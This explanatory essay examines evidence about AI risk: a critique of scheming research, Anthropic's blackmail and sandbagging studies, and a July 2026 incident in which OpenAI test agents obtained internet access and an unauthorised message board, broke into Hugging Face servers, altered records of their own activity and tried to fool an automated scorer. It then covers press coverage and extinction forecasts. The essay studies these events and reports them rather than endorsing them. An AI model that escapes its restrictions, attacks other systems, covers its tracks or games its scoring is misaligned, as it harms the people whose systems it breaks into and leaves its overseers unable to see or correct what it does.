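Summerfield and 11 colleagues worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They examined research on "scheming", which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. But the researchers had raised her almost as their child, and they mostly wrote down whatever impressed them. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began with the same hopes for a chimp named Nim, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim just asked for an orange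 over and over. After Terrace published his results, the funding dried up.

Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes such as the TaskRabbit story. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss as evidence of scheming had passed peer review at the time.

Another weakness is the lack of proper comparisons. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The result is consistent with scheming, but obedience explains it better. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is cheating, but the study's definition also covered moves that were merely unexpected, which may just have been bad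 moves.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that nobody has settled what would count as scheming. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and the model wavers between the two, nobody worries. If they tell it to finish a set of sums no matter what but also to shut itself down, and it wavers, people report that AI resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues think both results may show the same behavior in different scenarios.

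Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to wording that assumes a model has a mind. One paper concluded that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Its researchers had shown models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation, which is different from testing whether a model recognises its own situation. Another paper used the word "pretending" 137 times, and Summerfield and colleagues find this odd because a model can play many characters and has no settled identity. They compare such a model to an actor. If an actor plays a gangster convincingly, we learn little about how he treats people offstage.

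Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming. They think the danger is serious enough to deserve better experiments, and they praise some existing work for its controls and careful definitions.

### Replies, and a later experiment

People who run such tests have good answers to parts of this critique. If a company claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single case refutes the claim without a control group. That justifies the blackmail study as a search for holes in safety training, but not quoting the 96% as a measure of how models usually behave. Summerfield and colleagues are also a little unfair when they write that Anthropic's researchers "admit" in supplementary material how far the scenario encouraged blackmail, because the company had stated the main limits openly enough for Nolan to report them the same week.

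On wording, the defenders reply that deception can't be defined without saying that the deceiver represents the truth in some way. They add that if a model plays a character, the character's conduct is what matters, because that is what users deal with. The actor comparison has a weakness here because, unlike an actor with a prop gun, an agent with access to a company's email can send a real threat while playing a part.

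Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI models, unlike chimps, become much more capable every few months, so a team that waits to run every control condition may publish findings about models that nobody uses any more.

Anthropic has since tested a mundane explanation for the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools. In their account, when the model was given a scenario involving office emails, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

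Experiments bore out two predictions of this explanation. If the model is continuing a story about some AI, it should behave worse when the AI in the scenario isn't called Claude, and in a related test of sabotage it did. Training on better stories should also help, and training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fiction about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Changing the name is the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and the result supports their view of the model as an actor. This is not very reassuring, though, because blackmail would do the same harm whether it came from a drive to survive or from imitating a film.

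According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. The scores are weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose, both had been trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training a model on conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma looks more promising. It worked as well as training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of checks. These are Anthropic's results about its own models, so independent replication would help.

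### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had scripted. It grew out of a test that OpenAI had staged to measure how well its models could break into computers, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

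The agents were instructed to solve security problems. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress says that roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible and that this essentially set off the incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be "highly persistent and diligent" and to work well in groups. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but they obtained both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

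Descriptions of the event vary widely by speaker. OpenAI (2026) headed its first announcement, on 21 July, with its partnership with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August it was calling the event a warning shot. David Rein of METR, who did not work on the investigation, describes a "complex mini-society of AIs" living in OpenAI's infrastructure in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes a software engineer who found the agents' language "very hivemind/cult like".

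The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had six days and limited records. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

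They also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but wrote that they were not confident they would have noticed. Some agents had also worked out how to alter or delete records of their own activity. These limitations are a good reason to be cautious about detailed claims, such as why a particular agent did something. There is less reason to doubt the reported extent of the damage, because outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI check what the models had done on both companies' networks.

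The agents' behaviour fits some explanations much better than others:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the reports describe |
|---|---|---|
| The agents only followed instructions | They stay inside the test | They left it and attacked another company |
| They malfunctioned at random | Scattered actions with no common purpose | Hundreds of agents divided up the work over several days |
| They pursued a high score by any route | Cheating, above all where honest success is impossible | The attack was part of their research into fooling the automated scorer |
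| Each agent tried to preserve itself | Agents protect their own runs | Some gave up their own runs to help the group |

The explanation that fits best is that the agents were pursuing a high score, not freedom. They pursued the measured target instead of what people wanted, a problem Wiener warned about in 1960. They gained access to other people's computers because that helped them reach the target.

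The most startling details may also have ordinary explanations. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and after some delay it tried an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. Observers have called such behaviour sacrifice, but OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, and a language model's output depends heavily on the text it is given, which here included thousands of messages from other agents. Those messages would also help explain the cultish tone, much as practising against each other explains the odd English of Facebook's bots. The 700 participants should not be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack, because most ran on the same model and they could read the same messages. The attack was still a serious problem for Hugging Face's engineers, since the agents coordinated effectively whatever the cause.

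Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She offered the number as a feeling, and there is no scale to check it against. The incident fell short of a takeover in three ways. As far as anyone can tell, the agents' aims did not reach much beyond the tests. They left a huge record of what they had done, and Hugging Face contained the breach. If runaway AI means AI that people can no longer correct or stop, this incident did not yet qualify. However, for several days nobody at OpenAI corrected the agents, because nobody there knew they were attacking Hugging Face.

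### One cockroach or many?

Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (*The Nation*, 2026), Futrelle counts four break-ins by Anthropic's agents and one by Meta's. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* adds the Chinese company Moonshot AI to the list. According to CBS News, the Anthropic and Meta incidents happened during internal evaluations and seemed smaller in scope than OpenAI's, and Anthropic was bringing in METR researchers to help find out what had gone wrong.

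Researchers also found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI's agents on an obscure German wiki. The exchanges had begun in May, and some of the agents discussed ways to cheat in their evaluations. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a widely used code library. The researchers who uncovered this said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Independent researchers allege that the agents hit more than two dozen other sites, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Futrelle wrote.

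Futrelle compares the reported cases to finding a cockroach in a flat, because seeing one usually means there are many you don't see. This is a sound argument that the known cases are an undercount. The public didn't notice the wiki messages for months, and several cases came to light only because outsiders looked. But the run of bad news in August and September is poor evidence that agents suddenly became worse that summer. The exchanges on the wiki had begun in May, and companies probably searched their records harder once Hugging Face was in the news. Calculating how often agents go wrong would also require the number of test runs in which nothing went wrong.

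### Two readings of the same event

Futrelle concludes from the summer's events that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. He cites warnings from insiders, including a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an Indian Express opinion piece by an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, takes the opposite view. It says that the test had "ill-defined guardrails" and that its designers were supposed to prevent what happened. It also says that words such as "agents", "messages" and "message board" exaggerate what the programs can do and hide the actual problem, the industry's economics.

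The two pieces agree on more than their titles suggest. Both authors accept that the agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not intend this. Both also call for regulation. Neither claims the agents have superhuman intelligence, and Futrelle writes that they are not living beings and can't feel excitement.

The charge against the test's designers is well supported. According to Axios, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack. The Indian Express reports that in one case the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff investigated, repaired the fault, cleared the agents' messages and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers failed to grasp the wider meaning of what they had found.

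The opinion piece is weaker when its author argues from the nature of language models. He calls them statistical pattern generators without sophisticated internal reasoning, and concludes that talk of autonomous agents with cognitive powers is untrue. Even if his description is accurate, unauthorised code still ended up on 41 servers. He also uses the vocabulary he objects to, writing that the agents "were trying to optimise their scoring data" and "might have calculated" that stolen credentials would help them win.

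### Do human-like words mislead?

The worry about vocabulary is much older than language models. In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named parts of their programs after mental faculties. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, he wrote, has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead himself as well as his readers. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything.

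The same test works on the Hugging Face story. With the human-like words removed, the story is that copies of a program wrote text where other copies could read it, that the text changed what those copies did, and that the process ended with intruders' code on another company's machines. This version still includes the coordination and the break-in, but it no longer suggests an inner life, because that suggestion came from the words "society", "cult" and "sacrifice".

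Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reviewed this problem in September in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They describe 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human, and find no strong evidence that language models have intentions in the full human sense. They suggest that even an ordinary verb can mislead, since "ChatGPT says" presents the program as a speaker. But they also discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. Such language can be useful without being a claim about the program's inner life. They offer "agentic tool" as a middle way, meaning a system that acts with some independence towards a specified goal while people remain responsible for its purposes and limits. The term describes OpenAI's agents fairly well, although the limits on them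 failed in July.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like wording changes what readers believe about AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave American readers seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some readers got human-like wording, such as the statement that nobody knows how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Others got versions with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, they all answered questions about who is to blame for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

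The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured "no difference" on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe. Their opinion of AI's effect on society and their faith in safety testing both fell, but the data did not establish whether their views on losing control had changed.

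So the opinion piece's claim that vocabulary subtly primes readers has little support so far, at least for effects within a single sitting. The experiment doesn't rule out a slow effect over years of headlines. It also tested calm explanatory articles, and a story about a swarm of agents with a secret message board may affect readers differently. The vocabulary could matter more among specialists, as McDermott feared, because they decide what to test and what to conclude from the results.

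### Are negligence and loss of control rivals?

The opinion piece in effect accuses the test's designers of negligence, though it doesn't use the word. Negligence is a judgment that people failed to take the care they should have, while loss of control describes a situation in which nobody can steer or stop something for a time. Both can be true of the same event. If a farmer burns stubble on a windy day and the fire spreads to the next farm, he has been negligent and the fire is out of control. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing, which supports both descriptions.

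According to TechCentral.ie's summary, OpenAI's report concluded that without proper safeguards, agents can get around controls and, in OpenAI's words, "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That conclusion covers both the agents' behaviour and the company's failure to put safeguards in place. A critic may reasonably suspect that OpenAI would like readers to remember the behaviour and forget the missing safeguards.

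The two predict different things about what happens when developers take proper care. If negligence was the only problem, ordinary diligence should end such incidents. OpenAI has promised tighter isolation, more monitoring and quicker escalation of alarms, and has slowed some of its research. Several of its mistakes look avoidable, such as missing the earlier signs. But the company had tried to keep the agents offline and separate from each other, and they got around both restrictions. Other developers also had agents that broke into real systems. Perhaps the developers were all careless in similar ways, or perhaps a capable program that keeps looking for a way out is hard to contain. The break-in at Hugging Face can't settle this, because OpenAI had left gaps in its safeguards.

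Later incidents could settle whether careful developers can keep control of AI, but only if people agree beforehand on what proper care requires. Otherwise, after every escape somebody will be able to point to a precaution that the developers missed, and no evidence could refute the claim that careful developers can keep control.

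## How do the news media and the public take up these stories?

Hardly anyone outside the field has read the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Most people learn about it, and about AI risk in general, from headlines, television interviews and social media. Researchers who have counted articles found that the coverage, at least in the years before the alarms of 2026, was a more ordinary mixture than the stream of killer-robot stories that critics of AI hype often describe.

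### What the counts show

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines that UK news media ran between January and May 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. They used inductive thematic analysis, drawing their themes from the headlines instead of starting with a fixed list. The headlines presented AI both as a promising answer to society's problems and as a danger, a portrayal Roe and Perkins call "complex and at times paradoxical". Headlines are the part of the news that most people see, but editors write them to attract readers, so they may be more dramatic than the articles themselves.

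Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles that mentioned AI on the most visited free English-language news sites, over twelve months centred on ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used frame semantics, which identifies the role each thing plays in a sentence and so distinguishes "AI threatens jobs" from "engineers test AI". In the six months after the launch, attention to AI rose tenfold, the stories relied more on experts and political leaders, and AI became more closely associated with danger.

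Reporters can write more about danger without being credulous. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also more nuance and criticism than people had assumed.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from around the world by the kind of AI risk they discussed, which makes it possible to compare coverage of extinction with coverage of present harms. Societal risks made up 50.6% of the sample, cognitive risks 14.2%, content safety 8.3%, existential risks 7.2% and environmental risks 1.9%. If each article was counted only once, the remaining category, legal and rights-related risks, made up about 18%. Societal risks got about seven times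 as much coverage as existential ones. Outlets on the political fringes, both left and right, reported more on AI risks than those in the centre, but their priorities were much the same.

The mix of risks in the news also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles using a list of risk types from MIT and calculated the share of each country's articles that mentioned each type. Chi-square tests, which check whether counts differ by more than chance would explain, found differences between countries for every type except privacy and security. These tests don't measure how large the differences are.

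These counts give every article equal weight, however many people read it. If people read articles about existential risk ten times as often as the others, that 7.2% of the articles would account for 44% of all the reading. A critic who says that extinction dominates what people see could therefore be right even if it is a small part of what journalists write, but she would need readership figures to show it. Both of the studies that sort articles by risk came out well over a year before September 2026, and the share may have been much higher by then.

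### Strong and weak narratives

Media scholars draw a broader distinction, proposed by Bory and colleagues, between "strong" and "weak" narratives about AI. Tucker (2025) explains and applies it in *WHO and artificial intelligence*. Strong narratives present AI as human-like, conscious or superintelligent, or as a force that will transform everything and demands urgent action. Weak narratives describe a particular application in a particular setting, such as translation software in a police station. "Weak" refers to the system's narrow scope, not the story's importance.

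A strong narrative can be hopeful or frightening. The claim that AI will soon cure all disease is as strong as the claim that it will kill everyone, so boosters and alarmed researchers both tell strong narratives. Reporters can also turn the same event into a strong or a weak narrative. The Hugging Face break-in is a weak narrative if a reporter explains which servers the agents reached and which safeguards OpenAI had removed, and a strong one if she describes a new form of life breaking out of its cage.

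Tucker read all eight foresight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in the introductions, where they justified the urgency of the exercise. The body of the reports dealt with problems such as poor data, bias and missing infrastructure. It is not surprising that headline writers open with a transformed world when even some technical reports for health officials do.

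In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) offer a commercial explanation for why sensational stories spread further. They interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about which AI stories dominate and which are missing. The missing stories were about everyday life, including gardening, cleaning, heating and care for the elderly. Chubb and colleagues conclude that these stories are less sensational and so attract less attention and advertising revenue. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the paper acknowledges that they record what academics believed about the media.

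Besides money, one plausible reason is that extinction concerns every reader, while a faulty benefits program concerns the people in one city and requires an explanation of how the benefits work. Another is that films have made the story of machines taking over familiar to nearly everyone. But neither reason guarantees an audience. Researchers had warned of extinction for years without causing a panic, which makes the reaction to one resignation in September 2026 harder to explain.

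### One resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still held OpenAI shares. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views.

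Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

Coxon's date and Hubinger's probability soon merged, although Coxon had given no probability and Hubinger's was for a later date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) said an Anthropic "whistleblower" had put the chance at more than 10% by the next football World Cup, in 2030. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by that World Cup would be about 4%. He did not say the risk was even, and he may well put more of it in the later years, since he fears systems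 that do not exist yet.

Coxon then went on television, appearing on CNN with Anderson Cooper on 9 September. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summarized him as saying that we don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. A Polish report, TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć*, covers more of the interview. Coxon said that current models could break into systems and perhaps do great damage to infrastructure, but were not clever enough to cause extinction. That danger would come with recursive self-improvement, which he considered a very real possibility in the near future. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026) used his more vivid remark that AI development doesn't look that different from *The Terminator*.

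The same evening, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody really knows how to estimate it. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, repeated the 10%, he said yes, and she replied, "Wow... oh my God." *Newsnight*'s own post about the interview, which NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces, opened with this exchange, so people who read only the opening saw the 10% figure without Hinton's caveat.

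Some journalists pressed harder for specifics. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Scott Detrow asked Coxon what the threat could look like. Coxon described an AI that could hack any device, do biology far beyond today's scientists and control every robot at once, but he did not describe a sequence of events. Asked what he had already seen, he cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI could spontaneously decide to go rogue. But the agents in that attack were pursuing a high score, and the attack is not evidence of the powers he described.

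### Marcus and Ball

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, answered on 10 September with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against people who had called him a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the two companies think, having spent about three years there. But he saw less reason to believe that these people understand how the world works outside their technical field.

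Marcus's main objection is that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how AI would kill every human being, even if it became superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged. He finds the attempt in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing, and he thinks such writers know nothing about how wars work.

This is a good argument against a confident forecast of extinction. It is less effective against Coxon, who had said that AI could kill everyone, whereas Marcus's title denies that it will. The lack of a detailed plan also proves little by itself, since a weak chess player can't say how a grandmaster will beat him. But the analogy assumes that the war resembles chess, where the better player has all she needs on the board, and Marcus argues that real wars depend on supplies, factories and luck.

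In October Marcus appeared on Fox Business, which headlined its report *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). He had not changed sides since the previous month, though someone who reads only headlines might think so. He expects AI to cause deaths, objects to letting companies police themselves, and rejects the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. These views do not fit a debate between alarm and reassurance. The news site Zeteo, for example, framed the Coxon affair as such a debate, with a pair of essays "from each side". Soares argued that the threat is real, and the critic Paris Marx doubted the industry's warnings in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx). This format at least lets the same readers see the objections.

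Anthropic's Dario Amodei also went on CNN. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. But he refused to give a probability, because a single number makes the outcome sound random when it depends on what companies and governments do. He thought the chance of disaster was very low if they took the right path and possibly higher than Hubinger's figure if they took the wrong one. This is a reasonable point about policy, but a forecaster could still estimate how likely people are to choose each path.

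In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published in *Prospect* on 7 October, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had started the panic, especially as the researcher was saying nothing new. Ball was dismayed at how little anyone had questioned where the claims came from. He wrote that journalists had assumed the people who make the technology must know best, because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate and has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose work the rest of us can't understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

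Kapoor and Narayanan warned reporters about this habit in 2022. Their list of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism includes treating a company's researchers as neutral parties, describing AI as though it acted independently of people, comparing it loosely with human intelligence, and presenting a system's limitations as only the opinion of "skeptics". The list mainly addresses coverage that makes a product sound better than it is. A reporter could avoid all eighteen pitfalls and still not know how seriously to take a 10% chance of extinction, because that depends on what Hubinger's expertise covers.

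### What does building a system qualify someone to forecast?

A forecast of extinction answers several questions at once, and insiders know more about some than others.

| Question | Who is well placed to answer |
|---|---|
| What do people in the laboratories believe? | Insiders, as direct witnesses |
| What can unreleased models do? | Insiders, and outside testers with access |
| Do present methods keep models to what people want? | Safety researchers such as Hubinger, more than a pretraining researcher such as Coxon |
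| Will AI research keep accelerating? | Insiders in part; also economists and people who know chips and power supply |
| Could a hostile superintelligence kill everyone? | Biologists, engineers and military planners in part; nobody has observed one |
| Would companies and governments stop in time? | Officials, political scientists and historians, as well as insiders |

The later questions greatly affect the estimated risk. Suppose an insider somehow knows that there is an 80% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 50% chance that it would be hostile. The chance of a hostile superintelligence is then 40%. If such a system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 0.4%. If it had a 50% chance, the total risk would be 20%. So even an insider who knew the first two numbers exactly could be wrong about the total risk by a factor of fifty.

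Ball is right that building AI doesn't qualify anyone to state the final figure, and Herbert Simon's failed chess forecast supports him. But insiders' testimony still matters where they have an advantage. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence concerns his own work, so it is more useful evidence than his 10%.

People with technical experience don't all reach the same conclusion either. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that we may already have something like AGI. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (Mounk), he considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The test Ball applies to Coxon also applies to Kaplan. He can't conclude from knowing how these systems work that a more capable one would be harmless.

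One alternative is to ask people with a good record of prediction. The Irish Times cites a study of 89 "superforecasters" and other experts that put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38% by the end of the century. It also cites nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer, but concludes from the spread that "we are clueless". The estimates differ partly because AI could more easily kill most people by 2200 than everyone by 2100, but that is unlikely to explain an eightyfold difference. People who have predicted elections and wars well may not be as accurate about AI, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts have underestimated progress.

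If nobody can give a reliable number, that counts against confident dismissal as much as confident alarm, because not knowing the odds doesn't justify treating them as zero. A reporter can usefully ask which of the questions in the table an expert has studied, and report the answers separately.

### "Superintelligence is arriving"

The next big warning came on Sunday 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote on X that superintelligence is arriving and that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the post at length. Wang could hardly imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He urged the industry not to accept a "handover" of society to AI.

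He was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the claim was unverified, while ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the problem "was recently solved".

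The difference matters because Wang's argument rests on the proof. He reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so an AI that can do the proof should soon be able to do the research. Even if the proof is correct, this doesn't follow, because AI research has bottlenecks that a proof does not. Wang himself listed the remaining gaps as know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". His warning about control is easier to accept, partly because it is such a modest claim. Few people would expect to control a process they had left fully unconstrained.

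Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's post but noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. In a follow-up, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improvement.

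### The politicians

Common Dreams collected the replies from Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wanted a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said neither could wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called on "the new Democratic majority" to impose both and to stop new data centres. He and Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would prohibit building or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that when they announced the bill, the Senate was in recess and Congress was doing little about AI.

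President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down in September, and his administration has relied on the companies to police themselves. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was less dismissive than his best-known line suggests. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the laboratories must own their risks, and that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other of AI incidents, which suggests that the government takes the danger seriously.

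Belief in the warnings doesn't follow party lines. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired a Senate hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to make forecasts at OpenAI, described companies racing towards superintelligence. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guesses that there is about a 50% chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. On the left, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein answered Wang's post by saying that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the "technofascists" who own the software. Sanders distrusts the same billionaires but takes their engineers' warnings seriously.

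Common Dreams quotes her and, two paragraphs later, reports "experts and laymen alike agreeing" that rushing ahead is beyond imprudent. It also gives Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction but omits his remark that nobody knows how to make such estimates. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), a piece from Britain's Channel 4 News published two days before Wang's post, is just as stark. It calls Amodei "Doomer Dario" and highlights Hinton's phrase "alien beings".

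### What does the public fear?

The most common fear about AI in polls may be the more familiar one of unemployment. A survey by the think tank Data for Progress found that most American voters think AI is likely to increase unemployment, according to Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out About AI*. Futurism doesn't give the percentage or the wording of the question, which makes the result hard to interpret. Voters who expect unemployment to rise may not fear it, for example if they expect a small rise that won't affect their own jobs. Marcus, whose argument the article reports, thinks the fear is premature. He points out that Anthropic's own researchers found no systematic increase in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022.

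Wording matters even more for extinction. Imagine a voter who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century and a 70% chance that it will raise unemployment. She could give all of these answers without changing her mind:

| Question | Her answer | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause human extinction? | Yes | Public fears AI will kill us all |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | No | Public shrugs off AI doom |
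| Should preventing extinction by AI be a priority? | Yes, because 5% is a lot | Public demands action on killer AI |
| Which is more likely, extinction or lost jobs? | Lost jobs | Public more worried about work than about doom |

The last headline is wrong even if every respondent answers as she does, because the question is about what is likely and the headline is about what people worry about. Someone can worry more about a 5% chance of extinction than about a 70% chance of higher unemployment.

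Even the word "superintelligence" could now distort a poll. Common Dreams had to explain that Wang meant a system far beyond the best human minds, not Trump's alternative word for artificial intelligence. If a pollster asks whether the government should ban superintelligence, some respondents may think of that system and others of the chatbot on their phones. Pollsters could avoid the problem by describing the system without naming it, or by asking respondents afterwards what they took the word to mean.

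## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

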